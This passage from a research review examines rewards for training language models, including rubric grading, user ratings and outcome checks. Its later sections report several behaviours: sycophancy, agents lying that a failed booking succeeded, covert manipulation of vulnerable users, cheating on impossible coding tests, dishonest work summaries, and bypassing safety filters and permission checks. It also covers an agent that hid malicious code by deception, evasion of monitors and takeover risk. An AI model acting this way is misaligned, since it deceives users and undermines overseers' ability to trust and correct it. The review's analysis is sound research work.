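During training, this agent began using deep empathy more than eight times as often and praised users more, while advice stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues interpret this as real empathy replacing shallow problem-solving. That may be right for many scenarios, but the reward would also rise if the simulated users simply liked praise. A student who wants to drop out over one bad exam might need to hear an argument that upsets her for a while, but an agent scored on her mood within ten turns has little reason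 to make it.

A stricter simulated user made training less effective. This user accepted 33% of the agent's approaches instead of 52%, and revealed less about its feelings. Among agents that used private reasoning, the one trained on strict users scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for the one trained on ordinary users. It also did worse with strict users, scoring 44.7 compared with 59.6. This is probably because an agent that rarely improves a user's mood gets few rewards to learn from, as happens when bookings nearly always fail.

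### Whether a mood score is verifiable

Wang, Ma and colleagues call their reward verifiable because each change in the score follows deterministically from the persona, the conversation and the user's goals, and comes with written reasons. But a model judge assigns the mood score, not a fixed program, and it can give the same wrong score twice. The written reasons may explain the score without showing that a real student would feel that way. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no unique right answer.

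The hidden intention gives the score a firmer basis than an ordinary grade has. The simulated user has information about the student's parents that the agent lacks, and whether the agent found out about them is close to a matter of fact, though how many points the discovery is worth is a judgment.

More seriously, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the score of 79.2 partly measures how well the agent learned to please DeepSeek-V3. SAGE's scores reportedly correlate with those from an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, but training can raise such a score without helping people, as happened with Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator.

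Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, object that SAGE uses one model both to hold the conversation and to grade it. When they used an off-the-shelf model to reward a companion chatbot for sounding human, the reward kept rising while the chatbot wrote strange messages that the judge wrongly rated as human. They therefore trained their own judge, using messages from models and from people, including pairs of annotators who had chatted with each other for four or five days. A judge that saw only single messages still rewarded replies that sounded human but made no sense in context, so they also trained it on whole conversations.

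Mood scores also raise the credit assignment problem. Suppose the student's mood goes from 40 to 70 after one reply and to 60 after the next. If the reward for each reply is the mood that follows it, the second reply gets 60 even though it made her feel worse. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in mood instead, which here would be +30 and then −10. These rewards give the agent feedback on each reply, and they add up to the total improvement of 20 over the conversation. *MICA* represents the user's needs as three numbers rather than one mood, and rewards each reduction in their distance from zero.

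Making the user feel better is only one aim of a supportive conversation. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) combines an emotional objective with a cognitive one and changes the balance between them as the user's needs change.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Rubrics can cover several aims at once. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rubrics written by experts, by language models, and by both together. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations. For RubricHub, a collection often used in training, models generated the criteria from reference answers. During training, a model judge decides which criteria each reply meets.

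Suppose a woman asks whether the itchy, discoloured skin on her father's shins is eczema. The agent describes venous dermatitis, which is caused by poor circulation in the legs. It says he should see a doctor because ulcers can form, but it also wrongly says the condition is contagious. The criteria below resemble those in HealthBench, with weights chosen for illustration.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? |
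|---|---|---|
| Describes common features of venous dermatitis | 5 | Yes |
| Explains that other skin conditions can look similar | 4 | No |
| Advises seeing a health professional | 6 | Yes |
| Gives a reason to seek care, such as the risk of ulcers | 5 | Yes |
| Contains factually incorrect information | −8 | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

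$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reply earns 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 points for what it includes and none for avoiding errors, out of a possible 28, so its reward is 0.57. HealthBench's own formula subtracts the penalty and divides by the positive points only, which gives (16 − 8) / 20 = 0.40.

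If the judge doesn't notice the false claim, the reward under the first formula rises to 24 / 28, or 0.86. If nobody wrote a criterion about errors, the reward is 16 / 20, or 0.80, and one more sentence about similar conditions would raise it to 1. In both cases the woman may start avoiding her father for no reason, but fixing the first requires a better judge, while fixing the second requires a better rubric.

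### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write short fiction without new human labels or a stronger model as judge. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward on that criterion was the share of the other seven it beat.

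Training began with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counted for half the reward, and the older ones shared the other half equally. With three criteria in use, a story that beat five of the seven others on the newest and four and two on the older ones would get

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{5}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{4}{7} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.57$$

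The researchers chose 100 steps because, when they trained on only one criterion, the stories kept getting better on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

The trained four-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. A model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had picked the trained model's story at random 70.5% of the time, so they were responding to real differences between the stories.

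This result supports the view that judging can be easier than doing. The judge never improved, but it helped train a writer that people preferred to the judge's own version. The writer was still no better than larger models, winning 28% of comparisons with an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The method also raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for question-specific rubrics. Motwani and colleagues used only 13 general criteria, so good results may not require a rubric for every question. But they derived those criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the training signal still contained physicians' judgement from the same source as the test. They didn't ask people to evaluate the medical replies.

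### Rubrics from a hundred expert examples

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment company Vanguard on an agent that rewrites a user's question as a search query rather than holding a conversation. Experts graded only about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria and checked that a model judge using these criteria ranked queries as the experts did. The judge then scored queries throughout training without further help from the experts.

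The judge gives each query 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria. Preserving the user's intent has the largest weight, 0.35. Keeping the key names and adding specific terms have weights of 0.25 each, and clean wording has a weight of 0.15. A query with 2 points for intent and wording and 1 point for each of the others scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The reward combines this score with one computed by a program, which measures how highly the search engine ranked passages containing the answer.

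Graded scores of this kind are dense rewards. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of eight attempts contained any difference in reward for GRPO to learn from. The program's graded search score raised this to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to at most 44.6%, so nearly all of the increase came from a fixed program.

The rubric improved the searches. An answer appeared in the top three results 74.0% of the time with the rubric, 71.9% with the graded search score alone and 68.0% with the pass/fail reward. However, searching with the user's original question, without rewriting it, also reached 71.9%. The questions came from a public collection with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works where only experts can recognize success.

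### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what goes wrong when rubric training runs longer. They trained models, mostly a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on medical and science questions. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate.

To find grading errors, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same replies. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had these three judges compare replies from the trained and untrained models, both with and without the rubric. If strong judges prefer the trained model's reply only when they use the rubric, the rubric probably omits something or gives it too little weight.

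GPT-4o-mini's scores rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. Both graders made similar mistakes. They often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required claim, or made a related claim instead.

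The panel members are also models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75, which supports treating GPT-4o-mini as the weaker grader. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, in the same range as the panel, so some of the credits the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been correct.

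*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by planting known biases in a grader. In one version, a reply earned a bonus for praising itself. The agent learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and task, taking between 68 and 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred more often in good replies. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

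Even with better grading, training could improve replies by the rubrics' standards while making them worse overall. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's replies on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 for overall quality. Its replies were almost three times as long as before training.

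The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or other things to avoid. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a reply about venous dermatitis, but can't list every false statement an agent might add.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline, because the panel was told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness separately. No people compared the replies, and model judges have disagreed with customers about service. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model lost only 0.2 points for overall quality, and the panel was more evenly divided. A loss of factual accuracy still matters in medicine, whatever the judges thought of the length.

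### Which remedies helped

A more accurate grader wrongly credited about one-seventh as many criteria and roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine.

Stopping earlier also helps if the developer can tell when to stop. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then fell to 0.28, but the training reward did not reflect this decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

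In the same test, the untrained medical model could already satisfy most criteria when given the rubric. It scored 0.75 with the panel, while the model trained with GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without the rubric. Much of what rubric training can teach is therefore which items an unseen checklist is likely to contain. The warning sign misses what the rubric misses, however, because it measures how closely the model approaches its own rubric-guided answers.

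*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the checklist less predictable by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same question were graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO's comparisons between them stayed fair. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results on questions outside the training set.

On science questions, the ordinary model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, while the score of a model trained with half the criteria missing at each step fell 16.4 points. Late in training, the second model was 7 points ahead. Its lead on medical questions was 2 points. The two models' peak scores were much closer, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain less from leaving out criteria. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only for occasional checks because it cost 20 times as much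 as the training grader.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduced the role of the model judge. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a model copies that value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a fixed program compares the two. The judge handles only the remaining criteria. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others. In tests, this method produced fewer undeserved passes that an agent could exploit. The experiments used questions about images, but the same split would work for a travel desk, where a program could check the fare while a model judged the tone.

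These changes do little about criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors more weight and adding criteria for specific kinds of bad behaviour, but they didn't test either idea.

### Where human judgement went

With rubrics, people decide in advance what a good reply contains and then check whether a model can apply their criteria, instead of comparing the agent's replies themselves. This has advantages over quick comparisons. A physician can write a criterion with a textbook open and discuss it with other physicians, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes per answer. Rubric writers also have to settle disagreements like the one among the three psychiatrists before training begins.

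Zhang and colleagues give another reason to move people away from labelling, arguing that annotators who rate empathy come to favour replies they would want to hear themselves. Their system therefore has a model infer what the user in a conversation wanted, write replies of varying quality and grade them according to general principles. The person who originally annotated the conversation then checks the result and makes the final decision.

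Whether this works when judges know less than the agent depends on the criterion. If a criterion requires a particular fact, its author must know that fact, and a model gets no credit for a better answer. For example, an agent that correctly recognized a rarer cause of the father's rash than venous dermatitis would lose points under the rubric above for leaving out the expected description. A general criterion, such as one against incorrect statements, allows the better answer, but the grader must then know whether it is true.

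Fiction is easier to judge than medical advice because readers can recognize a better story without being able to write it. The frozen judge's success with fiction therefore doesn't mean that a weak judge could supervise medical advice equally well. Comparing graders with experts is also of limited use, because it shows where they disagree but not where both are wrong. The agents in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested what happens when an agent knows more than the experts who wrote its rubric.

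For some of these conversations, a better check becomes available later. A biopsy can show what caused the rash, and an exam can show whether a student learned from a tutor. Such results are slow to collect and depend on many things besides the conversation, but they can show that an agent was right when the people who wrote its rubric were wrong.

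## Deployed systems: training on user approval and on task outcomes

Most of the agents in these experiments were small, and few were released to the public. Companies train much larger models on similar rewards and release them to hundreds of millions of people, so problems that a laboratory test would miss can appear within days. But companies choose what to publish and seldom release two versions of a model that differ only in their reward, so it is often hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

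### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of giving them good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

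The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

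An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the honest reply leads by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

At $w = 0.2$ the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66, but at $w = 0.4$ it scores lower, 0.68 to 0.72. A moderate change in the weights can therefore change which reply training favours, even if both rewards stay the same.

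OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of each reward or report a test that removed only the users' ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that the mixture of rewards went wrong, but weaker evidence that users' ratings alone were responsible.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Results from its automated tests and from a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. The trial was a poor safeguard because such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

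Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to holding back models over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. In addition, it committed to giving more weight to another kind of human feedback, from experts who spend time with a model before release and look for different things than users do.

Milder sycophancy is still common. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with simulated users and found that the models were often sycophantic under ordinary instructions. Instructing them to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often in the opposite direction, by being cold or paternalistic.

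Users' ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did drop answers this way, including models that had learned to imitate good replies but had not yet trained on anyone's preferences.

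### Training on users' reactions

Meta ran a controlled comparison of the kind missing from OpenAI's account. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' choices. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

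| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from the annotator-based reward model, not from users. The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain (95% interval from about 1% to 19%), but the larger one is clearly real.

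People often give a heart as a pleasant conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model with the largest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't asked to stop. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A booking agent that asked so few would miss details it needs.

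Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts during live trials. But hearts measure something other than helpfulness, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't fix that. Han and colleagues write that they got up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the same model's helpfulness score.

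The models trained on hearts also became more cheerful, which may itself lead to more errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

### Harm that users don't notice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Claude. A model flagged those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions for the user. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

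Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or wording, often because these users expressed regret in the same conversation. So the ratings reflected only the harm that users had noticed. But these users saw no alternative reply, so the study can't establish what they would have preferred.

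A conventional reward model did somewhat better than might be expected from the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. The share of harmful choices barely changed when the reward model had more replies to pick from. This fits OpenAI's view that its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy, though in this test the reward model did little to reduce the problem.

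In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO, using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the agent could see. The simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking.

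A database check would have given each of those conversations a 0, so this is probably the strongest case for outcome rewards over user approval.

In another task, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the simulated users receptive to harmful encouragement. The agent learned to recognize these users from what they said about themselves and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer reading a few transcripts at random would probably miss this. Adding safety training, or using a model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some tasks but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because a small model played the users, the experiment shows that such behaviour can develop but not how often it would with real customers.

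### Reward hacking on checked tasks

A model can also exploit a program that checks results, if the program checks too little. For example, a model can pass a set of programming tests by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, without solving the general problem. Developers can measure this tendency by giving a model impossible tasks, on which it can appear to succeed only by cheating.

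*Reward Hacking* summarizes such tests from the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The table shows how often two models cheated.

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
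| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in all four conditions, but it still cheated on one in five programming problems when told not to. The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 attempts, in which case the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% would be three attempts. Cheating should be much rarer in ordinary use, where most tasks have an honest solution.

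Models may also misreport what they have done. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. The more capable model was dishonest less often in these tests, probably because developers work to reduce dishonesty. Customers who can't read code still depend on these summaries, some of which are dishonest even from the better model.

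### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit faulty checks might also become less honest in other situations. Published observations of Anthropic's models are mixed. *Reward Hacking* lists cases in which Mythos Preview made up input data and cited sources it hadn't consulted, but it reports no clear case of deception unrelated to the task and no sign of hidden goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports similar findings from the company's internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Dishonesty in one setting doesn't reliably predict dishonesty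 in another. The model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but it was less honest than recent Claude models when its instructions pressed it to make false statements.

These observations can't separate the effect of outcome rewards from the effects of everything else in training. A developer could separate them by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with exploitable checks and one with repaired checks, then comparing the copies in unrelated conversations.

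Williams and colleagues made a simpler comparison, testing models before and after training on user ratings. The models that became manipulative often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The manipulation may have stayed within the training tasks, or the tests may have been unable to detect it. The second possibility worries the researchers more.

Anthropic's written principles for Claude permit unintended strategies in faulty training environments. This may be a precaution against disobedience spreading to other tasks, since a model with permission to exploit a faulty task isn't practising disobedience when it does so.

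### Christiano's warning and Anthropic's assessment

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, is much more pessimistic about where such training leads. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

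Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a temporary fix. In Field's paraphrase, they argue that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than to genuinely help people. This applies the earlier argument about proxies, which also covers outcome rewards, to systems that people may be unable to correct.

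Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done and posed as a second person to win over the human maintainer. The incident shows that a capable agent can treat a person as an obstacle and deceive them to get a result, but one incident can't show how common this is or whether a training reward caused it.

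In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks repairing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control.

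Anthropic's September assessment is less alarming. The company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its model's misalignment as low, and its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception. However, Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it raised the rating from very low because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which is a reason to be cautious about results that depend on monitoring.

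The two assessments don't directly contradict each other, since Anthropic is describing one current model and Christiano is mostly describing future ones. But they support different expectations about whether better checks will be enough. Repairing the checks and watching the model closely may be enough for now if most cheating is still an attempt to finish the user's task. But future models may be able to recognize and evade whatever people measure, and a higher score would then be little reason to trust them.

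### What developers combine

Developers disclose only parts of how they mix these rewards.

| Developer and system | Training stages, in order | Disclosed sources of reward or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (2025) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, OpenAI's behaviour rules, users' approval |
| Meta, social chatbots (2024–2025) | Imitation, DPO, then reinforcement learning | Mainly annotators' preferences, with some user signals |
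| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | "Post-training and fine-tuning", order not given | Crowdworkers' preferences |

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal replies written by people or other models, then rewards it for several qualities at once, including correctness. OpenAI doesn't say in its account when a fixed program checks correctness and when a model or a person does, so readers can't tell from it how much of ChatGPT's ability comes from verifiable rewards.

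Anthropic discloses less about its rewards. According to its September system card, crowdworkers still help train its models by choosing between outputs, more than four years after Bai and colleagues described the practice. The card's description of training doesn't specify how much weight these choices carry or which other rewards were used.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recipe, for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained the characters first by imitation, then with a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and finally with reinforcement learning, where the main reward came from a model trained on annotators' choices. They tried several signals from users but kept only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and used them to select examples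 for imitation. They considered users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, whereas Han and colleagues at the same company had trained directly on hearts.

Programs and model judges had smaller roles. A penalty for long replies helped stop the model from repeating itself endlessly, and model judges tracked faults such as preachiness from one version to the next. Nie and colleagues write that verifiable rewards help models built for practical tasks, but that the goals of social conversation are too subjective for such rewards.

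In randomized live trials, seven of eight new versions increased how much people used the chatbots. The exception was version 12, for which one measure of use barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

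RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, also compared versions of its AI search with real users. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports that training on several rewards at once improved engagement compared with training only by imitation. Neither company's trials compared outcome rewards with human feedback. Both companies measured how people used the product, and people may use a chatbot more without being better off.

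Meta's records provide a small test of whether human feedback gets less useful as a model improves. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices for 72.5% of pairs from that month's batch, but only 57.2% from October's. For conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Adding the October labels raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%, and to 64.4% for conversations that annotators held themselves.

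The falling accuracy of old reward models suggests that Meta had to keep buying labels, but new labels remained about as predictable as before. In late December, a retrained reward model reached 74.2% and 66.9% on the newest batch, which gave no sign that annotators' choices were becoming random. This is weak evidence because it covers only three months of social chat, the reward model had more data each time it was retrained, and annotators judged which reply was more engaging, not which was correct.
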